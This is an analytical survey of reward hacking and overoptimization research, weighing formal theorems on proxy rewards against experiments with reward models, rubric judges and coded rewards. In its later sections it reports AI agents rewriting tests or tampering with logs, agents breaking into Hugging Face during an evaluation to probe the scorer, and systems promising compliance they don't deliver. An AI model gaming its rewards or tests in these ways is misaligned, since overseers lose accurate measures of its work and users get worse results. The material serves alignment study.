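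Their Theorem 3, *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns weaker optimizers. The agent starts from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximizes λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that mixture, so λ plays the role of 1/β in the usual training penalty. The theorem states that for any positive amount of information, some proxy with no more than that amount and some value of λ let the agent beat the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

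The proxy in the proof is the true reward scaled down, plus independent random noise. Scaling the reward down far enough makes the proxy's information about it as small as one likes. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward initially rises at a positive rate, equal to the scaling factor times the average variance of true reward among the starting policies.

For example, suppose 60% of the starting policies lead to one safe outcome with a true reward and a proxy reward of 1. The others lead to a vast number of unsafe outcomes, which have a true reward of 0 and proxy rewards that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

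| λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.03 |

Light optimization mostly moves the agent from typical unsafe outcomes to the safe one, but heavier optimization moves it to the rare unsafe outcomes that the proxy overrates most.

According to the abstract, constraining capabilities by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes", but the theorem is weaker than that. The gain can be tiny, and the theorem covers only one specially built proxy. It also gives a designer no way to choose λ, whereas the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues gives a stopping point if the designer knows how wrong the proxy can be. Cross and colleagues draw a similar practical lesson and recommend designs such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top share q of a starting set of actions. If 1 in 10,000 actions in the starting set is disastrous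 and q is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most 1%.

### A fixed objective that scores only outcomes

A designer can avoid the bound by rewarding actions instead of outcomes, as when developers train a system to imitate people. A reward for staying switched off takes very few bits to specify and preserves the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues focus on outcomes because a designer can then reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

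This matters for Marklund and colleagues' claim that their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". The theorem holds whether the proxy comes from code, human ratings or a written constitution, but only if its other assumptions are met. When a reward model scores a single written answer, the outcome is the answer itself, and the agent can produce any answer it chooses, so attainability is 1. If 1% of answers are safe and the threshold is 0.5, the bound is then 2.33 bits. The theorem is much more informative about agents whose rewards depend on distant consequences. Even for those agents, Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens when developers stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters, since such a system is not explicitly optimizing any objective.

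They also propose refining the proxy while the agent acts instead of fixing it in advance. The designer could give feedback, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. In the special case, this would remove the factor of a million. Once the agent knows which label the environment has drawn, it needs guidance only on the outcomes with that label, for which the bound is 2.33 bits. This works only if the agent asks before it does anything irreversible and the designer can judge the outcomes it describes.

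Some evidence suggests that learning preferences during training saves a lot of human effort. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model and a language model as new human choices arrived, and chose which comparisons to request partly by how uncertain the reward model was. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels would match a billion. Van Roy is an author of both papers, but this one measures how efficiently a system learns from labels and does not test whether an agent that learns this way avoids catastrophe.

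## What happens when real reward models are optimized?

The agent in Marklund and colleagues' first theorem always finds the best policy for its proxy. Real training does not, so researchers have to run experiments to measure how much true reward it gains or loses. Each experiment needs a stand-in for the true reward, and researchers have used functions they wrote themselves, larger reward models, panels of AI judges and answer keys. The choice of stand-in can determine whether the true reward appears to rise or fall.

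### Nine hand-built proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each setting and nine flawed proxies across the four, then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting.

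As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of these, it fell suddenly at the network size where the agent switched to a different strategy. In the traffic simulator, for example, only the larger networks learned to stop the automated car on the ramp.

Four of the nine proxies measure the right things but give them the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm. The other five substitute a different quantity, leave something out or measure only part of the road network, and four of them did harm. Omissions and substitutions were therefore harmful more often than wrong weights, but nine cases are too few to establish a rule.

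One of the substitutions worked well. It rewarded a plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score, which players normally raise by shooting. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they scored points by passing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues conclude that the two rewards were well aligned because surviving longer increased both. However, some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

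The count of five harmful proxies out of nine covers only the effect of larger networks. Another Riverraid proxy, which gives too little weight to smooth movement, is among the four that were harmless in that test. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

The count also depends on whose interests define the true reward. In the insulin setting, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin cost $0.32, so preventing a visit saved money only if it took fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin than that for each visit they prevented. A patient whose insurer paid for the insulin might consider the same result a success.

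Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between each proxy and the true reward. Some proxies led to hacking even though their correlation was clearly positive, but those with the highest correlations did not. They then tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. A detector based on the average difference in actions ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time on one traffic task, but only 45% of the time on the pandemic task. Random guessing would score 50%. Distance from a trusted policy, which a KL penalty also measures, was therefore an unreliable sign of harm.

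### Curves for a fixed gold model

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they optimized for each proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score.

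They found one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold score to zero. Then

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

The coefficient α mainly sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downward. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is β × d. One of the paper's captions gives α/(2β) as the highest gold score, but that is the value of d at the first curve's peak. The coefficients below are invented to show how the peak moves.

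| Method | α | β | KL at the peak, in nats | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.1 | 55 | 0.74 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.08 | 245 | 1.25 |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 2.8 nats corresponds to choosing the best of 43 answers and 11.1 nats to choosing the best of about 180,000. For reinforcement learning, reducing β by a fifth moves the peak to more than four times its original distance.

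Gao and colleagues chose the formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. Both formulas imply that the gold score eventually falls without limit, but this is an extrapolation.

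Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, and β accounted for the whole effect. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686, and four passes through them reduced it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

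Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The same KL divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimization under the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold score and to decline from it. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

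The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up doesn't capture any gap between the labels and what people want, such as when labellers approve of something that only appears right. They add that reward models may resemble one another, so the gold model may share some of the proxy's errors and fail to penalize them.

One of their sample questions, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water, illustrates the limit. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Choosing the best of 30,000 gives an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. More optimization produced a better answer by the gold model's standard, but most people would prefer "A sponge".

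### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true rewards of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain over the base policy is at most

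σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt.

The formula combines two limits. First, the base policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, and moving the average of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires at least g²/2 nats. K nats therefore allow a gain of at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the highest of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

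If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons support about 7 nats of optimization and 300,000 support about 13. Increasing the KL divergence beyond these amounts cannot raise the limit on the gain.

The model can explain why true reward plateaus but not why it falls. Its proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, and a larger budget never makes the average result worse. When true reward falls in real training, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as a neural network that generalizes badly from its comparisons.

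To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the smallest proxy's results don't distinguish the predicted √(ln M) from ln M. When the labels contained no noise, the results for the two larger proxies favoured √(ln M).

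If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. In these experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a pool of 8,192 per prompt rather than training a policy. Reweighting such a pool cannot produce a KL divergence above 9 nats.

### New comparisons in every round

Developers often collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that, if k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and d = 7.4, the score would rise from 0.74 with one round to 1.76 with four. They note that the gain cannot keep growing indefinitely as rounds are added.

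*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided each round restarted from the base policy. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did best. The improvements shrank after three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after four.

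Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, but this worked worse when Wolf and colleagues tried it. The average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. New comparisons could correct the reward model, but prolonged optimization had made the policy less varied, and it did not recover.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred such a policy's answers to the data set's reference answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed how win rate varied with KL divergence but did not remove the decline in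 win rate.

### AI judges and rubrics

In a newer form of training, an AI judge checks each answer against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics.

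With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then flattened. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria the judge had newly accepted at each checkpoint. In the medical runs, all three panel members rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score kept rising to the end. The panel still rejected 15% to 21% of newly accepted medical criteria, but this share did not grow.

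The evidence that a good enough judge keeps the true reward rising comes from a panel that used the same rubric as the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel members to compare answers from the strong-judge medical run with the original model's answers, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's completeness improved by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

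About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. If a rubric gives 9 points for mentioning facts and 1 point for avoiding false claims, an answer that adds three one-point facts and makes one false claim gains 2 points. Training made answers longer and increased the number of incorrect claims in them. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's neglected attributes, though Mahmoud and colleagues present their evidence as correlational and ran each configuration only once.

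They also suggest a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it answer, and measure how much less probable the same answers are when the policy doesn't see the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. But the gap can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, it kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

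*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar comparison, with a stronger judge from a different model family grading the answers every 20 training steps. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so the bias cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. This holds for a bias that is the same for every answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead models a judge's score as the true reward plus noise plus a bias that depends on the answer, such as one that raises the scores of long answers.

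Under that second model, diverging curves are weaker evidence. Suppose the stronger judge deducts 0.1 for every extra 100 words, whatever their quality. If training lengthens answers from 200 to 600 words without changing their quality, this judge's curve falls by 0.4. The curve would rise if the judge rewarded length instead.

### Rewards that a program computes

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The reward favored responses longer than the 256-token limit, so responses were cut off before they reached the answer at the end.

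The size of this collapse depends on the scoring. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Calculated from the published percentages, this score averaged about 0.10 before training (50% right, 40% wrong) and about 0.04 afterwards. The true reward collapsed when measured by accuracy but hardly changed on this score, because the original model was doing no better than chance. Sahoo and Shenk say a higher token limit would be needed to tell whether the model had learned not to answer or had run out of tokens.

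A model's real performance can also improve when it is trained on a wrong reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found substantial gains from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks even when the reward signal was spurious. Mahmoud and colleagues cite this result and infer that a gain during training need not reflect new underlying ability. A reward that carries no information about which answers are right cannot teach a model to find them, so these gains probably draw on abilities the model already had.

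Agents that use tools have more ways to raise a score. According to Wang and colleagues, they can rewrite the tests or tamper with logs or the interfaces that record results. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to have joined mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

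METR's own measurements have the same problem. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The time horizon measures ability, not the rate of reward hacking in training. But anyone who wanted to use such task scores as the true reward would first have to decide how to score cheating, and that choice changed this estimate more than twentyfold.

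### How often the true reward falls

| Study | Stand-in for the true reward | Optimization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Function written for each simulator | Networks 100 to 10,000 times larger | Fell for 5 proxies of 9 |
| Gao and colleagues | Gold model | Best-of-n up to about 10 nats, and reinforcement learning | Rose, then fell |
| Wolf and colleagues, first round | Gold model | Reinforcement learning past 200 nats | Fell below zero |
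| Wolf and colleagues, fourth round, restarted from the base policy | Gold model | Reinforcement learning past 200 nats | Stayed positive |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | Panel with rubric | Five passes through the training data | Rose, then flattened |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge | Panel with rubric | Five passes through the training data | Kept rising |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge | Panel without rubric | Five passes through the training data | Fell below the original model |
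| Sahoo and Shenk | Answer key | 476 training steps | Accuracy fell from 50% to 7% |

These results do not show how often overoptimization occurs in real training, because the researchers wanted to study it and chose settings where it was likely. Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be flawed, and Sahoo and Shenk's reward did not depend on correctness. Karwowski and colleagues found a rate of about one in five, but for randomly drawn rewards in small artificial environments.

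Falls are less common under light optimization, as in Gui and colleagues' best-of-32 tests, but no safe number of nats carries over from one method to another. Best-of-n with n = 8,192 reaches a divergence of 8 nats, while reinforcement learning in Wolf and colleagues' experiments passed 200, and much of that larger divergence may come from wording changes that affect neither reward.

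## Do the theorems apply to the training of real models?

Experiments with real reward models found overoptimization in some settings and steady improvement in others. The theorems can help a developer predict which will occur, but only where training meets their assumptions. Developers usually train a language model by fitting a reward model to comparisons of answers, training the policy against it under a KL penalty, and stopping well before the proxy reward reaches its maximum. The table compares this process with the theorems' assumptions.

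| Result | Policies covered | Optimizer | Form of the proxy's error | Pressure | Kind of claim | Does reward-model training fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Any set that contains an open set | Any | Any that changes how policies rank | None | Possibility | No, a network's policies contain no open set |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 2 | All feasible states | Any that approaches the proxy's maximum | Omits whole attributes | Limit | Guarantee of harm | Rubrics and tests fit better than reward models |
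| Fluri and colleagues | All | Exact, with or without a penalty | Small on average over the training data | Full | Possibility | Mostly, but training stops short of the maximum |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | A fixed pool of candidates | Keeps the top scorers | Follows a stated distribution | Limit | Guarantee about averages | Best-of-N comes close, but nobody knows the distribution |
| Kwa and colleagues, Theorem 3 | All | None | Heavy-tailed | KL near zero | Possibility | The model of text fits, but measured scores look light-tailed |
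| Kwa and colleagues, Theorem 4 | All | Exact | Light-tailed and independent of the true reward | Penalty tends to zero | Guarantee of improvement | No, the error seems to depend on the true reward |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, Theorem 5.1 | All | Any | Leaves a known correlation under the base policy | Finite | Bound | Yes, if developers can estimate the correlation |
| Karwowski and colleagues, stopping rule | All | Any path, checked in stages | Angle to the true reward below a known limit | Finite | Guarantee of no fall | Only if developers know the limit |
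| Marklund and colleagues, Theorem 1 | All | Exact, with full knowledge of the environment | Carries too little information about unrelated outcomes | Full | Bound on information | No, training stops early and the deployed model is fixed |

The theorems about finite optimization pressure apply best to the training of real models. For example, a developer can apply the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues to whatever model training produced, without knowing how training found it. The theorems with the most alarming conclusions mostly concern a limit or an exact maximum, so they apply less directly.

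Kwa and colleagues' assumptions about text generation closely match practice when a model writes a single answer. They do not hold for an agent that calls a search engine or waits for a user's reply, because the same action can lead to different results.

Their assumption about tails is harder to check. Open reward models look light-tailed, but the researchers say the reward models in OpenAI's overoptimization experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

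Their Theorem 4 needs the error to be independent of the true reward, and a natural weaker condition isn't enough. Suppose the true reward is a standard normal, and the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. Its error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the average true reward of the selected answers approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. Nearly all the highest scores come from answers with large errors, and none of those answers has a true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but the example still shows that the weaker condition fails.)

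### Optimizers that stop short

Maier and colleagues define the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* as the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They argue that it fails in every realistic case, for three reasons. No finite network can represent every function, the training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet, and the training algorithm returns parameters that are good but not optimal, often because developers deliberately stop it early.

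They treat these failures as further reasons to expect a gap between what developers want and what they get. But the failures affect the theorems differently. An unrepresentative sample changes the objective, so it adds to the proxy's error. Stopping early keeps the policy away from the proxy's maximum, where several theorems locate the worst outcomes. Early stopping therefore weakens any argument that relies on an exact optimizer.

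Reinforcement learning also learns only from answers that the policy writes. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with the smallest KL divergence raises its mean score by making answers that score above 1,000,000 far more common. The base policy writes such an answer only once in 10¹² answers. If a training run samples 10 million answers from a policy close to the base policy, the chance that any of them scores that high is about 1 in 100,000, so the run would almost certainly not find this policy directly. It could still reach it in stages, if answers with slightly inflated scores lead to answers with more inflated ones.

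With an exact optimizer, the same theorem can guarantee almost no gain in true reward. Suppose a designer tries to limit the value of extreme scores by maximizing a bounded function of the average proxy reward, minus the KL divergence, where the function can approach 1 but not exceed it. If the scores are heavy-tailed, some policies bring the function arbitrarily close to 1 with almost no divergence. Any policy whose objective is within 0.01 of the best possible value must then have a divergence of at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the true reward is light-tailed, every near-optimal policy gains almost no true reward. Bounding a function of the average leaves the heavy tail in place, but clipping each answer's score would remove it and avoid this problem.

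### More contexts than parameters

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues requires a set of policies that contains an open set, and the set that a practical language model can represent does not. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token contexts, and a policy can choose 49,999 probabilities freely in each, which makes about 10¹⁴ independent numbers. The policies that a network with 7 billion parameters can represent form a surface of at most 7 billion dimensions in this space, which is too few to contain an open set.

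So the premise of the theorem fails. A computer stores each parameter with finite precision, so the network has a finite set of policies. The theorem on finite sets then implies that some unhackable proxy is not equivalent to the true reward. This gives little reassurance, because with 16 bits per parameter the network has up to 2 to the power of 112 billion settings, and nothing suggests that a reward model fitted to human judgements would be one of these proxies.

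*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains an argument that works without an open set. Its Lemma 2 states that if some direction in policy space raises one return and lowers another, two policies a small step apart in that direction form a reversed pair. The same reasoning applies to steps in a network's parameters. The following derivation adapts the lemma, assuming that returns change smoothly with the parameters, and is not a published theorem.

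1. At some setting of the parameters, let g be the gradient of the proxy return and h the gradient of the true return. A gradient lists how fast the return changes with each parameter. Suppose both are nonzero and the angle φ between them is not zero.
2. Scale each gradient to length 1 and let v be the scaled g minus the scaled h.
3. Along v, the proxy return changes at a rate of |g| × (1 − cos φ), which is positive. The true return changes at a rate of −|h| × (1 − cos φ), which is negative.
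4. A small enough step along v therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The network before the step and the network after it form a reversed pair, so the proxy is hackable on the network's own policies.

The gradients of a learned proxy and the true reward will almost never point in the same direction. For a fixed policy, the gradient of the return is linear in the reward function, so the proxies whose gradient is parallel to the true one form a linear subspace of reward functions. This subspace has measure zero as long as reward functions can produce gradients in at least two independent directions. If the proxy's error has a continuous distribution, the probability that the proxy lies in this subspace is zero. A proxy is hackable if the two gradients point in different directions at even one setting of the policy's parameters.

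*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses a related quantity, the gradient of the training objective minus a multiple of the gradient of correctness. This difference measures how much a small change in the parameters can raise the objective beyond what better correctness explains. If the two gradients are not parallel, the difference is nonzero for every multiple.

The other half of the argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does not carry over to networks. Its Lemma 3 states that if the gradients of the true and proxy returns always point the same way, the two returns rank all policies in the same order. The proof requires that any two policies with the same return be connected by a path of constant return. This holds for the full set of policies that take every action with positive probability, because their visit counts form a convex set, but it can fail for a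 network. Suppose that as a single parameter increases, the true return rises to 3, falls to 0, rises to 2 and falls again. The proxy return rises and falls at the same points but peaks at 2 and then at 3. The gradients always agree in sign, but the proxy ranks the two peaks in the wrong order.

A learned reward is therefore almost certainly hackable. We can infer very little about harm from this, because training follows one particular path through the possible policies. In the earlier question example, the true rewards for useless, adequate and excellent answers are 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy is a pass mark that gives them 0, 1 and 1.

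Suppose a network answers two such questions with the same two parameters, one score for the adequate answer and one for the excellent answer. The useless answer has a fixed score of 0, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Describing a policy fully takes four numbers, two for each question, but the network has only two parameters, so its policies contain no open set. If all three answers start out equally likely, raising the first parameter by 0.09 and lowering the second by 0.027 raises the average proxy return from 0.667 to 0.674. The same step lowers the average true return from 1.333 to 1.309, so the proxy is hackable.

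Training would not take that step. It follows the gradient of the proxy return, and the true return rises as long as the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the true return is below 90°. The table shows what happens when training follows the exact proxy gradient in tiny steps until the proxy return is almost 1.

| Starting shares (useless, adequate, excellent) | Angle between gradients at the start | True return at the start | True return at the end |
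|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 56° | 1.33 | 2 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 58° | 2.1 | 3 |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 97° | 1.5 | 1 |

The same hackable proxy leads to the best possible policy from one base policy and does harm from another, because training this network makes the more common passing answer even more common.

In the harmful case, the reward functions are fairly similar, with an angle of only 41° between them by Karwowski and colleagues' measure. If the optimizer moved directly through visit counts, the true return would rise at first, but the network's parameters change the direction of movement. If the network also had an adjustable score for the useless answer, the angle between the gradients would be 82° and the true return would rise at first. A guarantee that depends on the angle between reward functions may therefore fail for a network even when that angle is known exactly, unless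 the developer also checks how the visit counts move, as the stopping rule requires.

### Does a reward model neglect anything?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a neglected attribute has no effect on the proxy. A reward that counts passed tests neglects code readability in this sense, and a rubric neglects anything its criteria don't mention. But a reward model takes every token of an answer as input, so a change to any part of the text can change the score.

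The difference matters because even a tiny weight on an attribute changes the conclusion of Theorem 2. In the example with the resource limit eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2 and a utility of x + y, suppose the proxy is x + w × y for some weight w and the floor on y is −100.

| Weight w on y | Final x | Final y | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −100 | −99.31 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | −13.12 | −12.43 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | −6.22 | −5.52 |
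| 0.1 | 0.60 | −1.70 | −1.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of zero, lowering the floor lowers the final utility without limit. With any positive weight w, the optimizer eventually stops because reducing y further would lower the proxy reward. The damage can still be large, but it grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

This protection lasts only while the weight stays positive for the answers that optimization produces. A reward model learns how strongly to respond to an attribute from comparisons of ordinary answers, and it may respond quite differently to unusual ones. If the score stops depending on factual accuracy once an answer is long and confident enough, the optimizer can then reduce accuracy without lowering the score. If the score starts to increase with inaccuracy, reducing accuracy raises the score even when it frees no resources.

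People also value some things that don't appear in the text a system writes. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then don't. Its theorem assumes that the reward depends only on what a system writes, while the user's utility depends only on the behaviour that follows. According to the theorem, such systems will, on average, promise compliance more often than they comply.

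A reward that depends only on the text and a utility that depends only on the behaviour are not enough to produce the gap. A reward model that scored each text by the average utility of the behaviour that follows it would meet both conditions and still rank every policy correctly. The theorem's conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that training favours verbal helpfulness. The paper still identifies a real difficulty, because someone who judges only the text may be unable to tell which promises a system will keep.

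Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose reward functions that refer to the full state of the world as one remedy for incomplete objectives. A reward model that takes a full answer as input has much less information, because the state of the world also includes whether the answer's claims are true and what its reader does next. The remedy also requires the system to keep every attribute the designer omitted at its starting value, and giving the reward model the full answer does not ensure this.

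Theorem 2 also concerns unlimited harm. There are only finitely many answers below a given length, so if utility depends only on the answer, some answer is the worst and the harm has a limit. The harm from an agent that acts in the world for a long time may have no such limit, and a reward model has more difficulty observing everything such an agent does. The theorem is therefore more relevant to agents than to chatbots, provided that the things their rewards omit can get much worse.

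### What the theorems license

Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimized. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, but the derivation above supports the claim that rewards learned by neural networks are almost certainly hackable. Whether this means they cannot be safely optimized depends on the meaning of "safely". If it means that no possible sequence of improvements in the proxy can lower the true return, the inference is correct. If it means that a particular training run leaves people better off, the table of starting points has two counterexamples.

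The paper supports the more cautious reading. Skalse and colleagues call for research on when hackable proxies are safe under limited optimization, and they acknowledge that, as of 2022, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care. They recommend considering alternatives such as imitation learning or limits on the policy, which is a reasonable precaution but does not follow from hackability alone.

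Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that modern development pipelines produce. Applying the theorem to a deployed system, rather than to its objective, takes a further step because the theorem assumes a perfect optimizer. The researchers describe KL penalties and early stopping as ways to limit what the agent learns about its environment, and the usual pipeline includes both. They also raise the concern that a deployed model with fixed parameters might still behave as if it were optimizing an objective, and they leave the conditions under which that happens to future research. The training method doesn't rule this out, but the theorem doesn't establish it either, so the claim about pipelines is stronger than the result.

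Another reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earned high rewards more likely by changing the network's parameters, but the trained network need not represent the reward or choose its actions to increase it. A coding agent that writes special cases for the tested inputs may simply have learned that this kind of code follows this kind of request. If the developers later changed the reward without training the agent further, its behaviour would stay the same.

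This objection weakens arguments based on the idea that a trained system searches for the proxy's maximum, including the use of Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues to predict what deployed systems will do. It doesn't affect hackability, the stopping rule or the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, because these compare the returns of policies, whatever the policies are trying to do. The coding agent's special cases earn a high proxy reward and a low true reward whether or not the agent has any concept of reward. A system's goal matters most in new situations, where an agent that seeks a high score might invent new exploits, while an agent with a learned habit would repeat its old exploit.

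Others read the theorems, or the accompanying experiments, as showing that failure is the normal outcome. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid environments for language models and concludes that reward hacking is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". The theorems support a weaker claim. Reversed pairs are structural, but whether training moves from the better policy in a pair to the worse one depends on the starting point, the network and the amount of optimization. Experiments in grid environments are evidence about how training proceeds there, but they cannot settle what happens with every proxy.

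Maier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by modelling stronger training as keeping an ever smaller top-scoring share of the models that training might produce. This lets them apply the theorems about tails to trained models. However, real training moves step by step from a base policy instead of drawing models at random and discarding the low scorers, so it may never reach a rare model with an enormous error. They also note that the theorems cover particular families of distributions. To get from a failing proxy to a loss of control, they must separately assume that capable agents will tend to seek resources and resist modification.

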